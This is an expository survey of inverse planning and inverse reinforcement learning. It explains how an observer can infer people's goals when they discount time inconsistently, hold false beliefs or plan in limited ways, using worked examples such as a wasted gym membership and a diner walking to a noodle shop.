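# Inferring goals from people who plan badly: models of time inconsistency, false beliefs and limited planning

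## Inferring a goal by running a planner backwards

Inverse planning is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. The observer, which may be a human or an algorithm, starts with a model of how people turn goals into actions and runs it in reverse to find the goal that would have led to the observed actions. Two close relatives are inverse reinforcement learning, from computer science, and structural estimation, which economists have used since the 1980s. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

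The inferred goal depends on the model of the person. Most work assumes that people plan well apart from random mistakes. But people also put things off, walk to shops they wrongly think are open, or stop thinking a move too early. These failings affect behaviour in systematic ways, so an observer who treats them as random can infer the wrong goal. Since about 2015, some researchers have therefore included specific failings in the model.

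### A street with a café and a library

A woman stands in the middle of a street of seven squares, three steps from a café on the easternmost square and three from a library on the westernmost. She is the demonstrator, the person whose actions the observer watches. The *state* is the square she stands on, and her *actions* are a step east or a step west. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, a step east always takes her one square east on dry pavement, but on ice it might do so nine times in ten.

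A *reward function* represents a goal formally by assigning numbers to states or actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used a simple one for figures moving through mazes, with a penalty for every step until the figure reaches its goal. On the street, if each step has a penalty of 1, wanting coffee is the reward function whose penalties stop at the café, and wanting a book is the one whose penalties stop at the library.

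A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *planner* is the procedure that takes a reward function and a picture of the world and produces a policy. If the woman wants coffee, a perfect planner sends her east from every square with probability 1. That makes a brittle basis for inference, because a single stray step west would rule out the café for good. Observers therefore usually assume the Boltzmann model, also called softmax, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

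$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect, under reward function $R$, if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plans sensibly afterwards. The noise parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better action. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it, her choices are completely random when $\beta$ is zero and become perfect as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

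Suppose she wants coffee. Counting this step, she reaches the café in 3 steps if she goes east first and 5 if she goes west first. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that she steps east is $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-5})$, or about 0.88. If she wants a book instead, the same calculation gives a 0.12 chance that she steps east.

To get from actions back to goals the observer uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed actions under it:

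$$P(R \mid a_1,\dots,a_T, s_1,\dots,s_T) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

If the observer initially gives each goal a probability of 50 per cent, seeing one step east raises the probability of the café to 88 per cent, and a second step east raises it to 98. With a noisier demonstrator, at $\beta = 0.25$, the first step would have raised it only to 62. The result also depends on prior knowledge. If the demonstrator is carrying an overdue book and the observer starts at nine to one in favour of the library, one step east at $\beta = 1$ leaves the café at 45 per cent. The observer can also predict the next step by averaging over the two goals. With $\beta = 1$ and even prior odds, there is a 79 per cent chance that a first step east will be followed by another.

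Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched short animations of a figure crossing a maze with three marked goals and, whenever the film paused, rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the figure keeps a single goal correlated at 0.82 with their ratings, and one in which the goal occasionally changes correlated at 0.97. The higher figure slightly overstates the method's success, because a crude rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96. The differences were larger when a second group judged in retrospect what the figure's goal had been at an earlier moment. The correlations were then 0.95 for the changing-goal model, 0.91 for the crude rule and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model.

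The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it could explain a detour only as noise. It fitted the first group's ratings best at $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 2.0 for the better model. This failure matters for the rest of the report because a fitted model treats whatever its planner leaves out as noise.

### Errors with a pattern

Researchers interpret the noise in different ways. Economists derive the formula by supposing that the decision-maker chooses perfectly but weighs something the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee. The first Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, treated the noise as plain error. A third derivation picks the distribution that assumes as little as possible while still matching the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that these approaches lead to the same choice rule, or very nearly the same one. All three also assume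 that, once the reward function and the current state are fixed, a deviation today doesn't help predict behaviour tomorrow.

But people often make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. Suppose the observer considers two reward functions. Under the first, a day without smoking is worth one unit more to her than a day with it; under the second, it is worth one unit less. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann model gives her a 27 per cent chance of smoking on a given day if she prefers not to and a 73 per cent chance if she prefers to. Each day of smoking therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers to smoke by about 2.7. If the observer starts at 99 to 1 that she wants to quit, a week of daily smoking moves the odds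 to 11 to 1 that she prefers to smoke, and a fortnight moves them to roughly 12,000 to 1.

More data make this observer more confident in the wrong answer, even if it also estimates how noisy her choices are. Under the Boltzmann model, if she wants to quit, her chance of smoking on any given day is at most one half, whatever the noise, so the probability that she smokes fourteen days in a row is at most 1 in 16,384. A contented smoker with little noise in her choices would almost certainly smoke on all fourteen days.

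Steinhardt and Evans ran a calculation of this kind in a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning. Their demonstrator, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious task she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. One model of Alice assumed that she plans well, up to an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the tedium of doing it. When she did finish, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to about where it had started. A second model, which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to immediate tedium, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

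Even an observer that is told the reward function in advance can make wrong forecasts. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who walks to work and takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann observer that knows she only wants a short walk still predicts route B for the fifth day, with high confidence, because it treats her four earlier choices as independent random errors. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies rather than single journeys, so that observing a habit raises the predicted probability that it will continue. This corrects the forecast but does not identify the cause of the habit.

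### A catalogue of flawed planners

Evans and colleagues took a more explicit route. They replaced the single near-optimal planner with a set of planners, some of them flawed in specific ways, and had the observer infer which one was at work together with the reward. Such a set, with the parameters that belong to each planner, is a *bias catalogue*. If $m$ is the planner and $\phi$ its parameters, Bayes' rule becomes

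$$P(R, m, \phi \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid R, m, \phi)\; P(R, m, \phi)$$

This version describes an unknown person by five components: a utility for each outcome, a set of beliefs about the world, a planner type, a number for how steeply the person discounts the future, and a noise level. The planner type determines whether the person's discounting causes changes of mind and, if so, whether the person foresees them. The observer starts by treating every value in a bounded range as equally likely, then divides the continuous quantities into a grid and works through the combinations. Each planner is a short program that a general inference procedure inverts, so a bias can be added by editing the program without deriving a new algorithm. The model still includes noise, but only to account for behavior that the listed flaws can't explain.

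The observer of the smoker could add one planner to the list, a person who wants to quit but gives in to temptation on 73 per cent of days. The smoker's daily record would then fit this planner exactly as well as it fits the contented smoker. Seeing her smoke more cigarettes would not change the odds between the two, but other actions could. If the tempted planner throws away a full packet on, say, one evening in ten, and the contented smoker does so on one in two hundred, then seeing her do it once multiplies the odds that she wants to quit by twenty. Adding to the catalogue therefore makes the observer less sure at first, and the observer then needs a wider range of behaviour to learn anything.

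Someone has to write the list of possible flaws by hand and decide how probable each one is before seeing any data. A short list may leave out the flaw the person has, and a long one may let almost any goal explain almost any behaviour.

### Where the method came from

The economic branch is older than the computer science one. Daniel McFadden published the logit formula for one-off choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices whose consequences unfold over time. Rust's example was a manager who runs a fleet of identical buses, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) still uses it as a test bed. Maintenance costs more as a bus accumulates miles, and each period the manager either keeps paying for it or replaces the engine, which resets the mileage. The economist uses the timing of the replacements to estimate the costs the manager had in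 mind. Control engineers had posed a similar inverse problem for simple linear systems in the 1960s, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to computer science in 2000.

Psychologists came to the idea by studying how people read intentions. By 2005, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, had treated the problem as one of inverting a model in which agents tend to act rationally given the constraints of their surroundings. The 2009 maze study grew out of that work. Its observer is a model of a human onlooker, so success meant agreeing with onlookers' judgments, since the animated figures had no real goals to infer.

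Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman combined these lines of work in two papers. The first, posted in 2015 and presented at a conference in 2016, covered false beliefs and time inconsistency. It compared its model's inferences with those of people who watched an imaginary diner choose among restaurants. The second was a workshop paper from autumn 2015. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, it added planners that look only a short way ahead and planners that estimate outcomes from random simulations, and showed that an observer who assumes people choose optimally can be wrong by an arbitrarily large margin in everyday situations. The group also wrote an online textbook with open-source code.

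The plain Boltzmann planner is still standard. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses essentially the same pair of equations, with beliefs added. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a verbal description of a scene into code, and a Bayesian inverse planner then infers the goal. Research on the limits of people's planning also continues. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for situations that best reveal how a person with limited mental resources plans.

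### Three tests of success

Researchers judge these methods by three standards, and a method can pass one while failing another.

*Predicting actions* is the easiest to check, since the observer only has to forecast behaviour it has not yet seen. But accurate forecasts can prove little about a person's goals. An observer who thinks the smoker loves cigarettes will forecast tomorrow's cigarette very well. Steinhardt and Evans give a starker example, in which a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time, and a model with the correct goal but a small error about how the tasks lead to it may well score lower.

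*Recovering the reward* means inferring reward values that match the true ones. In a simulation, the experimenter wrote the reward function and can compare the two directly. Researchers can't observe a real person's reward function, so they need a substitute. Evans and colleagues asked impartial people to judge the same behaviour and used their judgments as the standard, reasoning that humans are good at this in simple, familiar settings. They also listed finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

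In many applications, the reason to infer a reward instead of just copying the behaviour is to act well on that reward. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rates have varied so little that past behaviour gives hardly any direct guide to what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want and then computed how they would respond to tax rates that Denmark had never tried. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that a wrong model of the person can bias the reward estimates and invalidate conclusions about untried conditions.

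How much harm a mistaken inference does depends on the situation in which someone acts on it. Suppose the café is really worth 10 to the woman on the street and the library 2, but the observer has inferred 6 and 5. From the middle square, a helper using the observer's numbers still correctly sends her to the café. If the café were two steps further away, the same helper would send her to the library, although given her true values the café would be worth up to eight extra steps.

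## People whose preferences change with time

A smoker might decide on Monday to quit on Friday, then smoke on Friday even though she has learned nothing new. Evans and colleagues model this kind of time inconsistency with *discounting*, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. Her broken plan is then evidence about what she wants, because only some goals would lead her to both make the plan and break it.

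### How people weigh a delay

A *discount function* $D(t)$ gives the weight of a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now. Three forms are common:

$$D(t)=\gamma^{t}\ \text{(exponential)}\qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}\ \text{(hyperbolic)}\qquad D(t)=\begin{cases}1 & t=0\\ b\,\delta^{t} & t>0\end{cases}\ \text{(quasi-hyperbolic)}$$

Economists took the exponential form from Frank Ramsey's work in 1928 and Paul Samuelson's in 1937. Psychologists who worked with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed the hyperbola, according to *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015). The quasi-hyperbolic form also goes back to the 1960s, but it caught on only after David Laibson's 1994 dissertation. Its parameter $b$, which economists usually write as β, is a one-off penalty on everything that is not immediate.

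Evans and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a choice between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars a day later. At $k = 1$, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth as much as 55 dollars now, so the person takes the 100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the 100 dollars is worth 3.23 and the 110 dollars is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the 100. Any $k$ above 0.1 produces this reversal. So does the quasi-hyperbolic form with $b = 0.8$ and $\delta = 1$, under which the payments are worth 100 and 88 if the first is due today, but 80 and 88 if both are a month further off. An exponential discounter can't reverse, since she makes the same choice in both cases, waiting if $\gamma$ is above 0.91 and taking the 100 dollars if it is below.

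Only exponential discounting is consistent over time, a result that Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, credit to Robert Strotz's 1955 work. A person's choice between a reward at delay $t$ and another one step later depends on the ratio $D(t+1)/D(t)$. Both delays shrink as time passes, so she is sure to stick to her choice, whatever the two rewards are, only if the ratio is the same at every delay. If the ratio is always $\gamma$, then $D(t) = \gamma^t$. On the hyperbola with $k = 1$, the ratio rises from 1/2 at delay 0 to 31/32 at delay 30, so she is far more patient about a one-step wait that starts 30 steps from now than about one that starts immediately.

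Money is convenient for illustrating these ideas but poor for testing them. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that discounting applies to the moment when someone feels enjoyment or discomfort, and a person who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more, however impatient she is. Drinks for thirsty people are a better test. Crawford (2012), in *Behavioural Economics*, reports a 2007 experiment by McClure and colleagues in which 60 per cent of thirsty volunteers chose juice immediately over twice as much juice in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30 per cent chose the smaller drink.

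O'Donoghue and Rabin also argue that any noticeable short-term impatience rules out the exponential form. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares 1 per cent less about tomorrow than about today must care roughly 40 times less about a day one year from now, and nobody does. Of the other two forms, the quasi-hyperbolic better fits their suspicion that nearly all of the inconsistency is a bias towards the present moment, though they concede that there is little direct evidence comparing the two.

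### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

A discount function alone does not determine what someone will do, because the value of starting something today depends on whether she will carry on tomorrow. Laibson (2018) describes a sophisticated smoker, who knows that she won't quit next week though she wishes she would, and a naive one, who is sure she will quit next week though she has failed for years.

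Evans and colleagues capture both in one recursive planner. It has a counter $d$ for the number of steps between the present and the moment the person is imagining:

$$P(a \mid s,d)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q_d(s,a)\big),\qquad Q_d(s,a)=\frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action she expects to take in it. When she acts, $d$ is zero. The two types differ only in how they predict $a'$. The naive planner draws it from $P(\cdot \mid s', d+1)$, so she assumes she will weigh tomorrow's options tomorrow the way she weighs them today. The sophisticated planner draws it from $P(\cdot \mid s', 0)$, the rule she will actually follow tomorrow. Both judge the result of that action from today's standpoint.

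Skalse and Abate's gym example shows how much this term matters. A woman can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home. If she exercises, she receives a reward of +30 one step later from the benefits. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. She discounts by $1/(1+t)$, and for simplicity her choices contain no noise.

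At the start, buying and then exercising is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it is better than going home. Once she has paid, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better.

The naive planner imagines being at the gym with the counter at 1, where exercising looks worth $-8 + 10 = 2$, so she expects to exercise and buys the membership. When she gets to the gym, the counter is back at 0, and she goes home. The sophisticated planner predicts this in advance. She sees that she would skip the workout and waste the fee, so she doesn't buy the membership.

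Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, who settles on the best plan at the start and sticks to it. She buys and exercises. Her counter keeps running when she acts, so at the gym she still finds exercising worth 2. Her behaviour can therefore depend on how long ago she made her plan, and an observer who first meets her halfway through would need to know that. The other two types can always follow a rule that depends only on the current state. A sophisticated planner's best choice today may depend on how she will break a tie between equally good future actions, so Skalse and Abate assume that she chooses each with equal probability. Under exponential discounting all three types behave the same way, which is why most work on inverse planning has not needed to distinguish them.

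### From a wasted membership back to a goal

Now suppose the observer knows the fee, the effort and the discount function, but not how much the woman enjoys the benefits. Call that amount $E$. A naive planner buys if $-1 - 8 + E/3$ is positive, which requires $E$ to be above 27. She then skips the workout if $-16 + E/2$ is negative, which requires $E$ to be below 32. Buying and then going home therefore puts $E$ between 27 and 32. The same reasoning gives the other ranges:

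| Planner | Never buys | Buys, then goes home | Buys and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | below 27 | 27 to 32 | above 32 |
| Sophisticated | below 32 | impossible | above 32 |
| Resolute | below 27 | impossible | above 27 |
| No discounting | below 17 | impossible | above 17 |

The observer can use the naive woman's mistake to narrow her enjoyment to a range five units wide. If a sophisticated woman stays at home, the observer learns only that her enjoyment is below 32. If the observer wrongly assumed that she doesn't discount, it would conclude that her enjoyment is below 17 and that exercise isn't worth the trouble to her, even if her enjoyment were actually 30.

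A consistent planner without noise would never buy and skip, whatever the enjoyment, because going straight home saves the fee. An observer who assumes consistent planning must therefore attribute either the purchase or the departure to noise, and can infer the wrong preferences as a result. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, if $E$ were 30, the woman would leave the gym without exercising less than once in a million times. If $E$ were zero, buying would cost her only 1, so she would mistakenly buy 27 per cent of the time and then almost certainly go home. The observer therefore infers that she gets nothing out of exercise. A naive planner with the same noise and $E = 30$ would buy and skip about 50 per cent of the time, so an observer who also considers naive planners has a much better explanation.

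The inference also depends on the shape of the discount function. The quasi-hyperbolic form with $b = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$ halves the weight of the next step, as the hyperbola does, but then discounts no further. With that form, the observer infers from the naive woman's wasted fee that $E$ is between 18 and 32. If the observer keeps the hyperbola but doesn't know $k$, it learns that $k$ is above about 0.4 and $E$ above about 22, with no upper limit on either, because a steep enough discounter would skip the workout however much she would enjoy the result.

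O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that economists separate $b$ from $\delta$ by combining decisions that trade off the present against the future with decisions that trade off one future date against another. Credit-card borrowing is of the first kind, and saving for retirement is mostly of the second. In studies of unemployment, the effort people put into looking for work is evidence about $b$, and the lowest wage they would accept is evidence about $\delta$.

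Naivety is harder to measure, because we must infer from the data what people predict about themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that people who sign up to alcohol clinics or Christmas savings clubs must have some foresight, since a fully naive person would see no reason to restrict her own options. But many of the same people still seem to believe that they will resist the cake tomorrow. Laibson's slides include this partly naive person, who expects to be biased in future but less than she will be. In the gym example with $E = 30$, a woman whose true $k$ is 1 buys the membership as long as she expects her future $k$ to be below 0.875. She then behaves exactly as a fully naive planner would, so we can infer from her behaviour that she expects a $k$ below 0.875, but not how far below.

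Foresight can also make someone seem more willing to do a task than she is. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a sophisticated person always does a one-off task at least as early as a naive person with the same preferences. She sometimes does an unpleasant task even earlier than someone with no self-control problem, because she doesn't trust herself to do it later. An observer who ignored her foresight might conclude that she doesn't mind the task.

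In their 2015 article the same two economists, who did much to popularise the model, warn against seeing present bias everywhere. People who buy snacks in small packets may be guarding against a binge, or may wrongly predict each time that they won't want many. They think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from differences in taste, prices and peer pressure than from differences in $b$. The observer's time step also matters. If monthly records sum up thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias, an observer using a model with monthly steps will infer enormous impatience and then mispredict a simple choice between today and next month. These are reasons to let an observer weigh several explanations, including differences in what people like.

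### Two systems, and a clock that never resets

Changing discount rates are not the only way to produce a broken plan. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, keeps exponential discounting but gives the person two reward functions at once. One belongs to a fast, automatic system 1 and the other to a slow, deliberate system 2. The person picks the action $a$ that maximises

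$$r_2(a)-\psi\,\big[r_1(a^{*})-r_1(a)\big]$$

where $a^*$ is the best action by system 1's reward function and $\psi$ is the cost of overriding it. In his example a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values them at 1 and 0, system 2 at −1 and 1. For a snack to eat now, she picks kale only if $\psi$ is below 2. If the snack arrives $t$ steps later, and the two systems discount at rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the limit rises to $2(\gamma_2/\gamma_1)^t$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.6$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.99$ it is 3.3 for a snack one step away. A dieter with $\psi = 3$ therefore orders kale for tomorrow and eats a doughnut today.

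Peysakhovich placed simulated dieters on a grid with one doughnut and one kale smoothie. Those who started next to the doughnut ate it, while those who started in the far corner took a detour around it to reach the smoothie. He then ran inverse reinforcement learning on a large set of these walks, supplying the true discount rates. The version that assumed a single, consistent reward function inferred that the dieters liked doughnuts, so a helper relying on it would offer them more. The correct two-system version inferred that only system 1 liked them. He also tested versions that were wrong about whether system 1 foresees that system 2 will later override it. Wrongly assuming foresight still gave the correct ranking of the snacks, but wrongly assuming no foresight did not.

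In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl infer a person's discount function instead of the reward function, which they assume is known. Their model uses continuous time, and the data are the moments at which the person switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally good at such a moment, so the method looks for the discount parameters that bring their computed values closest together. The paper tests this on two simulated tasks. In one, a person either spends her income or puts it in the bank, and in the other she moves a point along a line towards a small nearby reward or a large distant one. The best fit was close to the true parameters in both tasks. The paper does not test the method on human data, although the method is intended for studying human discounting.

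They also explain discounting differently, by supposing that a reward may vanish at any moment, at a constant but unknown rate. The longer someone goes without losing the reward, the lower she estimates the risk to be, and averaging over her uncertainty produces a hyperbolic curve. In the savings task she spends at first and begins to invest once the risk looks small. But she could have planned that switch on the first day, because time in the model runs from the start of the task and never resets. She therefore resembles the resolute planner, and her behaviour changes because of what she has learned. An observer who used this model on the naive gym-goer could not represent a plan that she makes sincerely and then abandons.

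The hyperbola's weights $1/(1+t)$ add up to infinity over an endless task, so a small steady reward would have infinite value. To avoid this, Skalse and Abate consider only tasks that are certain to end, while Schultheis and colleagues use a curve that falls somewhat faster.

### Which self's preferences are the goal?

In the table above, the quantity to be inferred is $E$, the enjoyment before discounting. Evans and colleagues make the same choice. Their simulated diner sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to a doughnut shop on the way, and they count the café as her preference because the café's undiscounted utility is higher. This definition of preference is a stipulation, and it matters when someone tries to help her.

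Suppose a friend could make sure that the woman buys the membership and exercises. Without discounting, this benefits her whenever $E$ is above 17. As she judges it at the start, it benefits her only if $E$ is above 27, and at the gym door she considers the workout worth doing only if $E$ is above 32. Exponential discounting avoids this conflict between dates, and Ericson and Laibson (2018) note in *Intertemporal Choice* that it supplies a single standard of welfare. For people who don't discount exponentially, the observer must decide which judgment to adopt.

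In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin defended the *long-run criterion* as the natural one in most situations. The criterion is what a fully informed person would wish now about her future behaviour. Asked in February, they say, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but on 1 April itself most people would put it off. Judgments made well in advance agree with one another, and only the one made when the work is about to start differs. Under hyperbolic discounting, too, the weights become more nearly equal the further ahead someone judges, so undiscounted reward approximates what she would endorse from far away. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, the criterion amounts to setting $b = 1$. This keeps the long-run discounting in $\delta$, which Evans and colleagues' version drops, a difference that is trivial for a trip to a café but could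 be large for a pension.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, object that choices alone cannot justify the long-run criterion. When a person picks one option in advance and the other on the day, some would trust the earlier choice because temptation has not yet distorted it. Others would trust the later one because they think people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Asking the person which choice to respect doesn't settle the matter. She has to answer before the moment comes, so her answer is another choice made at a distance, and the dispute is about whether to trust such choices.

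A cautious alternative is to call an outcome better only if it is better from every standpoint the person takes over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that most of their own welfare comparisons roughly pass this test, and they expect the long-run criterion to prevail partly because the two so often agree. In the gym example, the naive woman's behaviour can be criticised under this test, because paying the fee and going home is worse than going straight home from her first standpoint and no better from her second, when the fee is already gone. But the test doesn't settle whether she should exercise. With $E = 30$, exercising is worth 1 more than going straight home when judged from the first standpoint, and 1 less than leaving when judged from the second.

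Bernheim and Rangel's own rule stays closer to observed choice. It ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the timing and order of her decisions. This is extremely demanding for a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, because some sequence of daily temptations could lead her to give up almost anything. With daily steps, $b = 0.95$ and almost no long-run discounting, their formula implies that a reward 30 days away must be about 4.7 times as large as an immediate one before the rule ranks it higher, and a reward a year away must be more than 100 million times as large. They acknowledge that the rule may be useful only for problems with short horizons.

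They therefore explore a narrower version that counts only decisions that settle everything in advance, not those people make in stages. For ordinary saving problems, the judgment of the first moment then prevails. If the first period is short, this judgment comes close to the long-run criterion, which gives that criterion a justification still based on people's choices. But the two can differ when discounting is steep, as in the gym example. There, the long-run criterion favours exercise when enjoyment is above 17, while the first moment's judgment favours it only above 27, so a helper would still have to choose between them for any value in between.

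Peysakhovich considers it an advantage that his model yields one unambiguous standard, provided that system 2's reward function represents what the person truly wants. Someone who defends eating the doughnut would deny that it does. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, adapts a test that economists use for conflicts between people, and asks whether the self who gains from a change could compensate the self who loses. The test can support banning a vice even for a consistent, exponential discounter, if she can't borrow freely.

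Evidence beyond a person's choices sometimes gives a reason to favour the preferences she has at one time over those she has at another. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward whenever familiar cues are present. Choices made around those cues then rest on bad information, so the plans an addict makes beforehand are a better guide to her interests. The same argument would favour the smoker's plan to quit. It doesn't apply to the woman at the gym, because she judges the effort and enjoyment correctly on both occasions but weighs them differently.

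## People who are wrong about the facts

Someone whose preferences never change can still choose badly if she is mistaken about the facts. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly thinks the library is open. But he may be almost sure it is shut and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know the library is shut and be heading for the drop box.

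### A planner with beliefs

To allow for such mistakes, the observer represents the demonstrator's belief as a probability distribution $b$ over the ways the world might be. Let $y$ be one of these, such as "the library is open", and let $x$ be the place where she stands. After each observation $o$ she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, then chooses an action with the Boltzmann formula:

$$b_t(y)\propto P(o_t\mid x_t,y)\,b_{t-1}(y),\qquad P(a_t\mid b_t,x_t,R)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q_R(b_t,x_t,a_t)\big)$$

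$Q_R$ is now the total reward she expects, averaged over the worlds she considers possible and weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. It also reflects what she may learn on the way, so a detour can be worth taking for the view from the corner. Computer scientists call this kind of planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The planner reasons well from a belief that may be false, and she knows what her own actions do (describing people who are wrong about that takes a different model). Evans and colleagues model beliefs this way.

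The observer knows neither her initial belief $b_0$ nor her reward function, and infers the two together:

$$P(b_0,R\mid a_{1:T},x_{1:T},y^*)\;\propto\;P(b_0,R)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid b_t,x_t,R)$$

Here $y^*$ is the true state of the world. It determines what she sees from each place, so the observer can work out all her later beliefs from her first one.

### The café and the noodle shop

A diner stands outside a café where a meal is worth 5 to her. She could walk on to a noodle shop, where a meal is worth $N$. If the shop is shut, she will come back to the café, and the wasted walk will cost her 2. If she thinks the shop is open with probability $p$, setting out is worth $pN + 3(1-p)$ to her. Noise aside, she goes if this is more than 5, which means

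$$N > 3 + \frac{2}{p}$$

If she sets out, she must value noodles above about 5.2 if she is 90 per cent sure that the shop is open, or above about 9.7 if she thinks the chance is only 30 per cent. An observer who doesn't know $p$ can't tell which limit applies.

A confident diner with $N = 6$ and $p = 0.9$ and a doubtful one with $N = 12$ and $p = 0.3$ both value setting out at exactly 5.7. In the Boltzmann model they therefore set out equally often at every noise level, so seeing one of them leave the café gives the observer no evidence about which she is.

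Once the observer has seen her set out, learning $p$ also changes what the observer should believe about $N$. Suppose the observer thinks that $N$ is either 6 or 12 and $p$ either 0.9 or 0.3, with all four combinations equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, seeing her set out raises the probability that $N$ is 12 from 50 to 64 per cent. Learning that she was confident ($p = 0.9$) then lowers it to 60 per cent, while learning that she was doubtful ($p = 0.3$) raises it to 73 per cent.

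Now suppose the shop is shut and the observer assumes she knows it. Walking there would then lose her 2 for no gain, however much she likes noodles, so this observer treats the walk as noise and learns nothing about her taste for them. If there were a bookshop next door, the observer might conclude that she wanted a book.

### Evidence that separates belief from desire

Whether she looks up the opening hours can help show how likely she thinks the shop is to be open. Suppose she could check them on her phone, and the time and bother count as a loss of 0.5. Checking spares her a wasted walk if the shop is shut, so its benefit over setting out unchecked is $2(1-p)$, which is 0.2 for the confident diner and 1.4 for the doubtful one. Only the doubtful diner checks, because only her benefit exceeds 0.5. More generally, someone who sets out without checking must think the shop at least 75 per cent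 likely to be open. The lower limit on $N$ is then between 5 and 5.7, a much narrower range than before.

Her decision to turn back or carry on is also informative if she makes it before she knows whether the shop is open. Suppose she sees from a corner halfway there that the shop's windows are dark. If windows are dark 20 per cent of the time when a shop is open and 90 per cent of the time when it is shut, the confident diner's probability that it is open falls from 0.9 to 0.67 and the doubtful diner's from 0.3 to 0.09. Going back from the corner is worth 4 to each of them, which is the value of a café meal less half the wasted walk. Carrying on is worth 5 to the confident diner and 3.8 to the doubtful one, so only the doubtful one turns back. Turning back at the locked door would reveal nothing more about $N$, because every diner goes back to the café at that point.

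She may also say that the shop is nearly always open, which suggests the lower limit of 5.2. Her facial expression may help too. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (2018), Wu, Baker and colleagues asked participants to work out what someone had wanted and expected, based on that person's emotional reaction to an outcome. In every version of the task, participants could tell what the person had wanted.

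### Onlookers at the food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people infer beliefs and desires jointly. In their animations a student leaves his office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but only two can park there at a time, and he can't see one of the parking spots from where he starts. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck, looks behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. They judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears.

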